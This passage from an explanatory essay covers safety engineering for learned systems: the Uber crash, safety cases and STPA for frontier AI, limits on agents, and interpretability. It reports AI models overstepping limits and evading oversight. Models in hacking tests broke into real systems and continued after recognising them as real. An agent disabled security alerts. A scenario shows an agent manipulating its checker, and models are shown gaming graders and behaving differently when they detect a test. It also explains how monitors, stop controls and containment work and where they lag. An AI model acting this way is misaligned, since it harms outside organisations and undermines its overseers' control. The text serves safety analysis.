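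1. At each new classification, it reset its tracking of her, so it did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path.
2. With 1.5 seconds left, it planned to steer around her as if she were a stationary obstacle.
3. Moments later it identified her as a moving bicycle on a collision course and abandoned that plan.
4. It then slowed the car only gradually, because Uber's developers had disabled emergency braking and steering, which had behaved erratically.

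The unstable classifications are the kind of error that a learned component makes, while the other failures came from engineers' own rules and decisions. Better rules could probably have prevented the crash even with the same bad classifications. If the software had kept her earlier positions whenever the label changed, it would have had several seconds of evidence that she was moving.

The car was travelling at 40 mph (17.9 m/s) with 1.2 seconds left, so it was about 21 metres away. If full braking on a dry road slows a car by 7 m/s², it needed 17.9² / (2 × 7) ≈ 23 metres to stop. Immediate full braking would have slowed it to about 10 mph by the time it reached her. Braking two seconds earlier would have stopped it well short of her.

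The outcome of the reverse test, with perfect classifications and the same rules, is less clear. A stable label would have prevented the resets. But WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) and Smart Cities Dive both report that the system did not recognise her as a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and Smart Cities Dive adds that it did not predict she would cross. If the software relied on the false domain assumption that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks, a correct label might not have been enough.

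Engineers could have found all the faults in the designed software with the methods in earlier sections. Hitting a pedestrian is an obvious hazard, so coverage was not the problem. The tracking rule relied on stable labels, and a contract between the two components would have made that assumption explicit. The learned component had no faulty line of code that engineers could find and fix to stabilize the labels, but they could have measured how often labels changed, trained the network on more images of people with bicycles, and measured again.

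Fortune (2019) reports Uber's claim that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. The claim doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better perception and how much from better rules.

The remaining protection was the operator, who was watching a video on a phone. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one, and according to Fortune, the unit testing the cars had no formal safety plan. AMLAS likewise allows a car to hand control back to a driver when conditions exceed its limits, and the safety argument then depends on that driver paying attention.

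### Can a tested failure rate replace decomposition?

Engineers have long used parts whose internal structure they cannot derive from requirements. For example, they don't trace the crystals in a steel bolt to a hazard. Manufacturers test samples, and designers use the resulting strength or failure rate. On this view, a neural network is another such part, and engineers don't need to divide it into pieces with their own requirements if tests show that it fails rarely enough.

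There is a simple calculation behind this. Suppose a component fails on each encounter with probability *p*, and engineers test it on *n* independent encounters without a failure. The chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, they can reject *p* with 95% confidence, which gives an upper limit of roughly

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

If a car passes 50 stop signs per 1,000 miles and may miss one of them, its miss rate can be at most 2%. Recognizing about 150 different signs without a miss would demonstrate that it meets this limit. The signs have to be different because 150 frames of one sign are closer to a single test than to 150.

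Unlike a list of causes, a random sample of encounters includes causes nobody has thought of, in proportion to how often they occur. If faded paint makes the network miss signs, the sample will contain faded signs whether or not an analyst listed them. Engineers can therefore bound the total risk without listing every cause.

Demonstrating a very low failure rate by sampling requires an impractically large sample. For the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight for loss of wheel braking, engineers would need about 6 million flights without a failure. With a second means of detection, each component can have a less strict target, but only if common mode analysis supports treating the two as independent.

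A bound also applies only to the conditions in the sample. In an invented example, a network misses 0.1% of signs in clear weather and 5% in fog. In a region with fog 1% of the time, the overall rate is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% ≈ 0.15%.

If the manufacturer then sells the car on a coast with fog 20% of the time, the rate becomes

0.80 × 0.1% + 0.20 × 5% = 1.08%,

about seven times higher, although not one parameter has changed. A steel bolt also weakens in some surroundings, such as extreme cold, but metallurgists know many of the relevant conditions and why they matter. For a network, a new style of street lamp might matter or might not.

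Engineers can correct for fog if they have measured the component separately in each kind of weather. But this means dividing up the component's surroundings instead of the component itself, and the list of weather types can be incomplete too. Monitoring helps with conditions that a car can measure, such as light. Statistical checks can also flag inputs unlike the training data, though they may miss a gradual change.

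The bound also applies to only one version of the network. If engineers retrain it to perform better in fog, they may make it worse at something else, so the old tests no longer establish the bound. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to repeat the deployment stage for every update. Repeating the verification on the same images gives weaker evidence each time, because developers who see the results learn what those images contain. A manufacturer that updates its cars every month would therefore need a steady supply of new test encounters.

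## General-purpose AI models and agents

Engineers can specify what a stop-sign detector should output because it has only one task. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, may be used for tasks as different as translating a letter and writing code for a bank. Its developers train it on a vast amount of text, then train it further to follow instructions. An agent is such a model connected to tools, so that some of its output runs as commands that search the web, edit files or run programs.

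Under AMLAS, engineers assign safety requirements to a trained component, and the chain of requirements stops just below it. With a general-purpose model, the chain stops one level higher, because nobody can write a requirement specifying the right output for every use. A correct answer to a question about a poison might help a doctor or a murderer, so the danger depends on where the model is used, as it does with Leveson's automatic door.

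Developers write general rules for their models. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company tests whether its models follow a set of principles called the Model Spec, and whether they exceed their permissions or attack systems outside their task. These rules are the closest thing a general-purpose model has to a component requirement. But a rule against exceeding permissions means different things for an agent that books flights and an agent that maintains a database, so somebody has to refine it for each use. OpenAI also accepts that it cannot put a model in every possible situation, so it relies on tests in narrower settings.

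Methods that begin with a list of functions, such as aviation's functional hazard assessment, are hard to apply to general-purpose AI models and agents. Analysts can still begin with losses and with the product or organisation in which the model works. STPA does this, so it is an obvious method to try.

### STPA for an AI company's own agent

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) looked at the safety frameworks of companies that build the most capable models. He found references to workshops, expert discussions and forecasting, but no systematic method for identifying hazards. He then applied STPA to a scenario from an earlier sketch of a safety case.

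In the scenario, an AI company lets an agent help with its research without knowing whether the agent is trustworthy. The company also has monitoring models, software that passes tasks and results between the parts, a person who checks suspicious work, and a team that can shut everything down. Mylius treats the whole company as the system and the internet as its environment. He lists six losses and 18 hazards, then traces one loss and one hazard to detailed scenarios. One of the resulting chains follows.

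| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Loss | The company loses intellectual property |
| Hazard | The agent sends sensitive data outside the company |
| Safety constraint | The agent must not send sensitive data outside the company |
| Control action | The safety team shuts the agent down |
| Unsafe control action | The team shuts the agent down too late |
| Loss scenario | Managers want urgent research finished, and the team lacks the authority to overrule them |

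In another scenario, a command to reset the agent's memory fails because of a bug, and nobody checks whether it worked. In another, the agent persuades the human checker to approve bad work. This requires both a channel through which the agent can influence the checker and a checker open to influence, so an analyst who examined the channel and the checker separately could miss it.

Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that an unstructured analysis may miss, especially human and organisational ones, but doesn't claim that only STPA could have found them. The original sketch wasn't meant to be exhaustive, so the comparison can't show how much STPA would add to a finished safety case.

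The analysis also takes its hazards from an existing threat model, so it doesn't test coverage independently. In each of the four hazards that Mylius prints, the agent does something wrong. None of them would cover an employee who leaked the same code, even though the loss would be the same. The hazard "Sensitive data is outside the company's control" would cover both cases, and is closer to Leveson and Thomas's advice to define hazards as states of the whole system.

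Two of the four unsafe control actions he examines in detail don't quite fit the method either. A reset command that has no effect is a safe command badly carried out, and a checker's wrong verdict is faulty feedback. Leveson and Thomas deal with both in the fourth step of STPA, not the third. The scenarios are just as useful, but they don't support the claim that the four types of unsafe command are complete.

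Mylius treats the model as a controller and deliberately leaves its internal workings aside. If a controller follows a written algorithm, an STPA team can read the algorithm to find out why the controller would give an unsafe command. With a language model, the team can say only that the agent might be trying to exfiltrate data or might have misunderstood its task. Mylius gives five example causes, all in the people, organisation or ordinary software around the model.

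He covers only the deployment of the agent, not the earlier work of building and testing its safeguards. His example is also a demonstration, and he recommends a trial on a real system with information from its developers. He cites a pilot at Google as evidence that such a trial need not take much staff time. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service. Correcting them would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot concerned the service's reliability, not a language model.

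*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (July 2026) applies STPA to tools that use a language model to carry out hazard analyses. The researchers had built one such tool themselves. The controllers in their analysis are the language model, the software that validates its output, a voting procedure, a gate that controls the export of reports, and an on-call engineer. The researchers went through the four types of unsafe command and found hazards such as an unlogged call to the model and a report emailed with unresolved errors. They turned each hazard into a safety constraint.

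Ordinary software can enforce both of those constraints, because it can check whether a log entry exists or an error is still open. It helps much less with another hazard on their list, a doctored system description that steers the analysis, because the outcome depends partly on how the model responds to the text. Such errors matter when a language model assists with STPA of another system, as in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025). If the assistant overlooks a hazard in a braking system, for example, the analysis could omit it.

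### How safety cases divide the top claim

AI developers have borrowed the safety case from older industries. A safety case supports deployment only in a given context, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. The context for a braking system is a type of car on public roads, while for a general-purpose model it could be millions of people with different aims, many using tools the developer has never seen.

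*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should explain why their systems are safe enough, but it excludes downstream companies that build products on another developer's model. Those companies often decide what the model can control. The FAA's reason for certifying whole aircraft and engines applies here too, so a safety case for a model alone may not be enough.

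Some early safety arguments hardly needed to break hazards down into causes. AISI, the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), judged that models at the time lacked the capabilities to cause harms such as irreversible loss of human control, so capability tests were enough. If a model can't do something under any circumstances, there is no need to analyse its surroundings or list possible causes. AISI expected more capable models to need other arguments, and for cyberattacks they probably now do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability.

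*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments a developer can make for safety: the model is unable to cause harm, control measures are strong enough, the model is trustworthy although it could do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, credible AI advisers judge it safe. The paper divides the models and everything around them into subsystems. Developers assess each subsystem and then the risk from all of them together.

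Sufficiency depends on that final assessment. Ten subsystems form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and analysts can rule out only the interactions they can describe. In sketches from the same year, Anthropic called a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety "probably infeasible". It aimed instead for a clear argument that others can check, ideally one that bounds the probability of catastrophe.

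Mylius offers a more explicit breakdown in an appendix, where he turns the results of STPA into a safety case. In simplified form, the argument is:

1. The system is safe to deploy in a given context if it prevents every unacceptable loss.
2. It prevents a loss if it prevents every hazard that contributes to that loss.
3. It prevents a hazard if all the control actions that guard against the hazard work safely.
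4. A control action works safely if none of its unsafe versions occurs.
5. An unsafe version does not occur if mitigations block every scenario that leads to it.

The top claim follows if the mitigations work and five lists are complete: the losses, the hazards, the control actions, the unsafe versions of those actions and the scenarios. If a reviewer is 95% confident that each list is complete and treats gaps in them as independent, she can be only 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% confident that all five are complete. The main benefit of this pattern is that when an incident disproves an assumption, engineers can follow the links to the parts of the safety case that need revision.

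The sketch that Mylius started from relies more on adversarial testing, in which one team builds the safeguards before deployment and another tries to defeat them. A failed attack is evidence about all the safeguards working together, so it is useful even if the problem was divided incorrectly. The strength of that evidence depends on the attackers' skill, and a later model may find attacks they missed.

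### OpenAI's guidelines for training

In September 2026 OpenAI extended the idea to training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, and an agent in training may already be running code and using tools. OpenAI proposes that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as a goal it is still working towards, and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because of "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". A new level here means a more capable model rather than a more detailed description of the same one, but the effect on a hazard list can be similar, because a more capable model can do things that nobody had reason to list before.

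The technical guidelines fall under three headings, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*:

- Alignment training is meant to make the model act as its developers intend, for example by not rewarding it when it cheats.
- Containment restricts what it can reach.
- Monitoring looks for misbehaviour and can pause a run.

The guidelines do not cover deployment.

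This breakdown is by type of safeguard, not by hazard. The argument for it is defence in depth, the idea that if one safeguard fails, another may prevent or limit the harm. That is a good reason to have several safeguards, but it doesn't show that these three are enough, and the argument is much weaker if one cause can defeat them all.

OpenAI's guidelines include an item called "residual risk completeness", according to *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026) by Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI. Mowshowitz welcomes the guidelines but worries about what he calls "the enumeration pattern", and he doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that at each stage of development it evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities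 and access. An internal advisory group may review the decision, and a board committee may oversee it. People therefore judge sufficiency from test results. The Zave–Jackson test requires a deduction, which is possible for some single constraints but which nobody has yet supplied for a whole general-purpose model.

### Refining one constraint

Developers still have trouble enforcing the constraint that an agent must act only on systems it is authorised to touch. OpenAI withheld its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 partly because of what it calls "scope authorization". According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Mowshowitz, the model would continue with a task without asking the user's permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

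Engineers could refine the constraint into requirements on four layers.

| Layer | Requirement | Designed part | Learned part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent's passwords and keys work only on authorised systems | Access control | None |
| Network isolation | The agent can reach only the systems on an approved list | Network configuration | None |
| Instructions | The prompt names the authorised systems, and the agent keeps to them | The wording of the prompt | Interpreting the prompt and complying |
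| Monitoring | The monitor records every action, recognises unauthorised ones and stops the agent | Recording and stopping | Much of the recognising |

Network isolation gives the simplest argument. Let *L* be the approved list:

- *S*: if the agent acts on a system, that system is in *L*.
- *E*: every system in *L* is one that the agent may touch.
- *R*: if the agent acts on a system, it is one that the agent may touch.

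*R* follows from *S* and *E*, and neither is a claim about how the model behaves. An engineer who relied on instructions would need two other premises: that the agent acts only on systems it judges to be in scope, and that its judgement is right. Both concern learned behaviour, so the evidence for them has to come from testing.

No component can sense authorisation directly, because it depends on what the system's owner has agreed to. Engineers therefore need a substitute for it, as they did for "on the ground" in the A320. The network uses a list of addresses, and the model uses whatever it can infer from its prompt and from what it finds.

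Monitoring uses one learned system to judge another. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and automated investigators that examine anything suspicious. In July 2026 OpenAI tested new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which a model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. The test covered misbehaviour already known to OpenAI, so it is weaker evidence about how the safeguards handle new kinds.

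A monitor also has to be fast enough. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI can now stop further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of the command. If each step takes the maximum time, the total is just over an hour. Engineers could compare the delay of the water tank's valve with how fast the water rose, but an agent's speed varies with the task, and many harmful actions take less than an hour.

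### The evaluations that Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic tests its models' hacking ability with practice exercises in which a model has to find information hidden on another machine. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of such tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a model gained unauthorised access to real systems in six of those runs. The six runs made up three incidents, which involved three models and affected three organisations.

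The hazard was not new, since anyone listing the dangers of a hacking test would include an attack on a real system. Anthropic and the partner company that ran the environment both believed that it had no internet connection. Because of a misunderstanding between them, it had one. Premise *S* was false, and the other layers gave little protection:

- The prompt said that there was no internet access and set no limits on where the model could search. With working isolation this would have been harmless, because everything the model could find would have belonged to the exercise.
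- Anthropic had left out the classifiers and monitoring that it normally uses to prevent misuse, because it wanted to measure what the model itself could do. It acknowledges that this is safe only if the test environment is properly contained.
- Nobody monitored the logs in real time. The earliest incidents date from April, and Anthropic found them in July.
- Permissions could not protect the outside systems, because access to those depended on rules that their owners had set.

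The prompt, the safeguards and the monitoring were separate barriers on paper, but the same false belief about the network had weakened all three. It was a shared cause, like the excess speed at Warsaw. Van Lamsweerde's obstacle analysis would have led an analyst to ask how the environment could have an internet connection that nobody knew about, a question that can be answered without understanding language models. Anthropic says that carefully checking every possible internet path beforehand would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

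With the designed layers gone, the outcome depended on learned behaviour, which differed among the three models. In the four runs with Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of them, the model's written reasoning eventually identified the target as real, but this did not make it stop. Claude Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility that it was on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped once it had evidence that its target was real, although Anthropic would have liked it to stop earlier. Anthropic finds the pattern consistent with newer models responding better, but warns that three incidents on different tasks are not a controlled comparison.

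Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That fairly describes how they began, but it fits less well with the runs in which the model continued after identifying the target as real. Anthropic is also judging its own product, and when it disclosed the incidents it was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

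Testing on a sample would probably have missed the problem. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and a reviewer who read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have had an 88% chance of seeing none of the six. The low rate is also a poor measure of the risk, because it averages over many environments and depends on how many of them had an open connection.

In one incident, the model published harmful software that stayed available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. A monitoring team working to OpenAI's later targets could have taken about an hour to stop the agent, and stopping it would not have taken the software down.

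### How far outside limits reach

Many engineers would respond by putting the limits outside the model. If the network and the access controls determine what an agent can do, nobody has to decompose the model, and the safety argument again consists of parts that engineers designed and can test. AI control, the line of research behind the scenario that Mylius analysed, takes this approach and tries to build safeguards that work even if the model is trying to defeat them. OpenAI has also moved toward external limits. In November 2026 it wrote that it could not yet fully rely on alignment during research, so it trains frontier models with no live internet access. Its stop control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so each research task doesn't have to provide its own way of shutting down.

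This reply is largely right about the authorised-scope constraint. The argument from *S* and *E* to *R* is valid for any model, including one that nobody understands. External limits can also bound some other harms. For example, if a bank limits a purchasing agent to £100 a day, the agent can spend at most £36,500 in a 365-day year, whatever it has learned.

But *S* has to stay true while the agent works, and a capable agent, unlike a stuck float in a water tank, may search for ways around a barrier. Anthropic's models went through a connection that was already open. The models in OpenAI's July case escaped an environment that was meant to be isolated, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses misalignment in training and evaluation as part of the explanation. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that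 later tests of the rebuilt isolation still found faults, which the company says it has addressed. Engineers who install a more capable model can therefore make *S* false without changing anything in the network. They have to retest the barriers for every new model, and OpenAI continually attacks its own barriers with teams of its strongest models.

Outside limits also enforce only what their designers can express as addresses, files, commands or amounts of money. The £100 limit caps the agent's spending but does not ensure that it buys the right things. This matters more once an agent leaves the laboratory. A useful assistant may have legitimate access to a company's email, code and customer records, and it can do serious damage without touching anything outside *L*. OpenAI therefore relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system as its models gain wider access.

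In one of OpenAI's own cases, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to cover monitoring notifications too and disabled security alerts. It evidently had enough access to do so, and it may have touched only systems it was authorised to use. Now that engineers know about the problem, they can remove that access. But an agent that maintains software needs permission to change many other settings, and some of those will affect safety in ways nobody has listed.

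## Looking for parts inside a trained model

A safety argument depends on what the model has learned wherever limits imposed from outside the model don't cover its behavior. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for structure inside trained networks. If they found parts with clear functions, engineers could write requirements for those parts and extend the chain of requirements below the level of the whole model.

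Take an invented stop-sign detector. Suppose researchers find three groups of neurons, one that responds to octagons, one to red surfaces and one to the word "STOP", and that the network reports a sign whenever at least two of the groups are active. Engineers could then argue that the network will still report a sign whose paint has faded. The argument needs three things:

- Each group has to keep the same function. If the octagon group also responds to open umbrellas, a requirement on it means something different in the rain.
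- The groups have to account for all the behaviour that matters. If other neurons can suppress a report, the argument has left out a part.
- The account has to hold for images nobody has tested, such as signs covered in snow.

Engineers know much of this about a designed system because they built it. They know that the water tank has a float, a controller and a valve because someone installed them, and the valve's function stays the same when conditions change. For parts found after training, researchers have to establish all three points by experiment.

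### Causal abstraction

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) offer a theory of what it means to find an algorithm in a network. Researchers match each step of the algorithm to a part of the network. The algorithm describes the network if changing a step has the same effect on the answer as changing the matching part.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a small puzzle to test this idea. The input has four items, and the answer is "yes" if both the left pair and the right pair are equal, or if neither is. One possible algorithm first works out whether the left pair is equal, then compares that result with the right pair. Researchers can check whether a network works this way with two inputs, such as AABC and DEFF, for which the correct answer is "no" both times:

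1. They run the algorithm on AABC, but replace its result for the left pair with the result from DEFF, which is "unequal". Now neither pair counts as equal, so the algorithm answers "yes".
2. They run the network on DEFF and record the activations (internal values) that supposedly hold the result for the left pair.
3. They run the network on AABC and overwrite those activations with the recorded ones.
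4. If the network now answers "yes", it matches the algorithm in this case.

The share of cases that match is the interchange intervention accuracy.

The map from activations to steps of the algorithm plays the same role as α in formal refinement. Causal abstraction is more demanding in one respect, because the network and the algorithm must also agree when somebody interferes with a part. This agreement would help an analyst predict what happens if the part fails.

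But this evidence is much weaker than a refinement proof, which covers every behaviour of the detailed model. Researchers usually estimate intervention accuracy from a sample. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, a 2024 paper, describes work on large models as aiming for approximate causal abstraction, which relaxes the criteria. Suppose an algorithm matches a network in 99% of cases, and the network does something dangerous in one case in 10,000. Every dangerous case could fall within the 1% that don't match.

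Researchers also have more freedom than engineers in choosing the map. An engineer could "prove" the water tank safe by letting α map every detailed state to a height of 1 metre, but nobody would accept this, because anyone can measure the water's height. By contrast, nothing outside the network determines which activations mean "the left pair is equal".

### A circuit for one kind of sentence

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that carries out a particular behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for one in GPT-2 small, an early language model. They gave the model unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which it should complete with "Mary". Their circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words. These heads find the names, discard the repeated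 one and output the other.

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit.

**Faithfulness** means that the circuit alone performs about as well as the whole model. To test this, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The whole model scored the right name 3.56 points above the wrong one on average. The circuit's margin was 0.46 points smaller, so it achieved 87% of the model's performance.

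A circuit is **complete** if it and the model still perform alike after researchers remove the same components from both. This test can reveal backups that researchers missed. If a network has two copies of a mechanism and researchers find only one, their circuit can be perfectly faithful, but removing that copy from both will break only the circuit. GPT-2 small has such backups. When Wang and colleagues switched off all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the margin fell by only 5% because other heads took over.

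**Minimality** means that every component in the circuit should make a difference. Each head changed the margin by at least 1% of its original value in at least one setting.

Completeness was the hardest test. A set of 26 heads has 2²⁶ subsets, about 67 million, so the researchers could try only some of them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads showed little difference between the circuit and the model. A search that picked heads one at a time to maximize the difference found subsets for which it reached 3.09, almost the model's whole margin. A simpler circuit without the backup heads differed from the model by only 0.1 on the faithfulness test, less than the fuller circuit did, but its incompleteness was easier to show.

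The explanation also leaves out the network's other main components, the MLP layers, which process the information at each word. Wang and colleagues left these running throughout. When they switched off all but the first, the model could no longer do the task.

Even a circuit that passed all three tests would be complete only for choosing between two names in sentences built from 15 templates. The tests don't show what the same heads do in other text. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that one circuit found on a version of this task with sentences about two people scored 0.07 for faithfulness on that version, −0.41 on a version with filler and −0.62 on a version about three people.

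*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies Wang and colleagues' tests to how a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. A circuit of 79 heads keeps about 60% of the model's margin for the right answer, though one set of figures is slightly lower, at 49% for one kind of label and 59% for the other. A larger circuit of 189 heads does better than the intact model, and the paper calls it complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. But a circuit that outperforms the model doesn't describe it exactly, because some of the omitted components must be lowering the model's margin. The paper separately considers whether the chosen heads do the same job on prompts that weren't used to choose them, which is the kind of completeness a hazard analyst would care about most.

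### Many descriptions of the same network

Engineers who design a system know how they divided it into parts. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests would lead researchers to a single way of dividing a trained network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

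They found 85 circuits that reproduced the function perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid match by the second method, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, but only up to about four gates.

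These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models might behave differently. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers had only three neurons each.

Sutter and colleagues prove, more generally, that researchers can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task, provided they may use any reversible map, however complicated. The proof needs further assumptions, mainly that no layer loses information about the input and that suitable activations in each layer can produce any answer.

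Roughly, the proof works because the activations in every layer still identify the input. A complicated enough map can use them to look up what the algorithm would do with it, then supply activations that make the network give the same answer. In effect, the map contains the algorithm, which Sutter and colleagues call an extreme form of overfitting.

In practice, Sutter and colleagues matched an algorithm for the Mary-and-John task to language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. They reached 100% intervention accuracy even on untrained models with random weights. When they allowed only linear maps, a much simpler kind, they came close to a perfect match only with the fully trained model. This suggests that simple maps are more informative, but some evidence indicates that networks don't store all information linearly. Testing on new inputs also helps, since a complicated map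 trained on one set of names failed on sentences with different names.

A safety argument doesn't always need a unique description of what a network computes. If a network computes XOR, its rule can be described as "at least one input is 1, but not both" or as "the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the second is 1 and the first is 0". The two descriptions agree on every combination of 0s and 1s, so an engineer could use either to predict the network's output.

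The two descriptions lead to different lists of failures. In the first, one part detects that both inputs are 1, and if that part is stuck at 0, the answer is wrong only when both inputs are 1. The second description has no such part, so an analyst using it would miss this failure. Two descriptions may also agree on every tested input but disagree on an untested one. Non-uniqueness is therefore a bigger problem for exhaustiveness than for a sufficiency argument about a small, fixed set of inputs.

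### Features that change with the tool

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated topics, so it is a poor choice of part. Researchers therefore train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list, whose length they choose. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as rugby or Albert Einstein.

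If the features were the model's real parts, researchers with a long enough list should find a fixed set. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this on one layer of GPT-2 small with eight autoencoders, whose lists ranged from 768 to 98,304 features.

Leask and colleagues found that short lists of features leave things out. In the list of 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the list of 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". They also found that the features in long lists are often combinations of simpler ones. For example, a short list might describe coloured shapes with three colours and three shapes, while a long one might use nine entries such as "blue square". They then trained a second autoencoder on the features themselves. It split "Einstein" into features for scientists, famous people, Germany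 and several others, but accounted for only 55% of the variation among the original features.

They also measured how well the model predicts text when they replace the layer's activations with the autoencoder's version. The table shows the share of the layer's contribution to those predictions that is lost in the replacement. To measure the full contribution, they removed it by setting the layer's activations to zero for one column and to their averages for the other.

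| Features in the list | Missing, compared with zero | Missing, compared with averages |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 8.5% | 12.4% |
| 6,144 | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| 49,152 | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| 98,304 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

Making the list 128 times as long removes about three quarters of the shortfall, but the last doubling hardly helps. The remaining 2 or 3% is an average over text from the web, so it doesn't show whether the errors are spread evenly or concentrated in a few unusual situations.

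Features can change even when the length of the list stays the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. When the autoencoders had about 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B, Meta's language model, they shared only 30% of them. Engineers who link a requirement to a particular feature might lose that link when they retrain the autoencoder, even if they haven't changed the model.

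Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature from one autoencoder reappeared in about 75% of the others. The two studies used different models and numbers of features, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the features that rarely reappear matter much less. Removing a large number of them changed the model's predictions only modestly, while removing a quarter as many stable features harmed the predictions considerably more. The unstable features also occupy nearly the same region of the model's activations in every run, so the autoencoders seem to divide one region in different ways. The researchers could build more stable autoencoders, with little loss of accuracy, by pooling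 features from several runs.

This is encouraging for describing a model's average behaviour, but hazard analysis often concerns rare cases. The unstable features are active on about 0.18% of tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. A feature this rare has little effect on average accuracy, but it could matter a great deal if it affects how an agent reads an unusual instruction. Most of the unstable features respond to things like punctuation and fragments of words, so few of them are likely to be dangerous, but average accuracy can't rule out that some are.

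### Better tools and partly designed models

Many researchers would reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique or complete to be useful. Engineers can use it if it helps them predict or change what a model does. The best results from 2025 and 2026 support this.

One method is circuit tracing, which Anthropic researchers described in 2025. They replace parts of a language model with a more readable substitute, then trace which features influence which others on a single prompt. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they traced a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". Replacing the features for Texas with those for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". They reported useful insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each trace describes only one prompt, so analysts would need many to learn how the model usually behaves.

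Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a tool called the Jacobian lens that works across many prompts. For each token in the model's vocabulary, they calculate which direction in the activations makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later, and average this over 1,000 prompts. This lets them read an activation as a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to produce, even if it never produces them.

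The lens has found things that would interest a safety analyst. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it showed that the model had detected a bug in some code and had identified suspicious search results as a prompt injection, an attempt to control the model through text it reads. The lens also showed the words "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of the systems that had scored it, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code.

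Using the lens, Gurnee and colleagues also sometimes found words such as "fake" and "fictional", which showed that a model had recognised a test. When they removed these representations, the model could reveal harmful tendencies that had not appeared in the test. This is a serious problem for estimating failure rates by testing, because such estimates rely on the domain assumption that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, and the researchers found evidence against that assumption inside the model.

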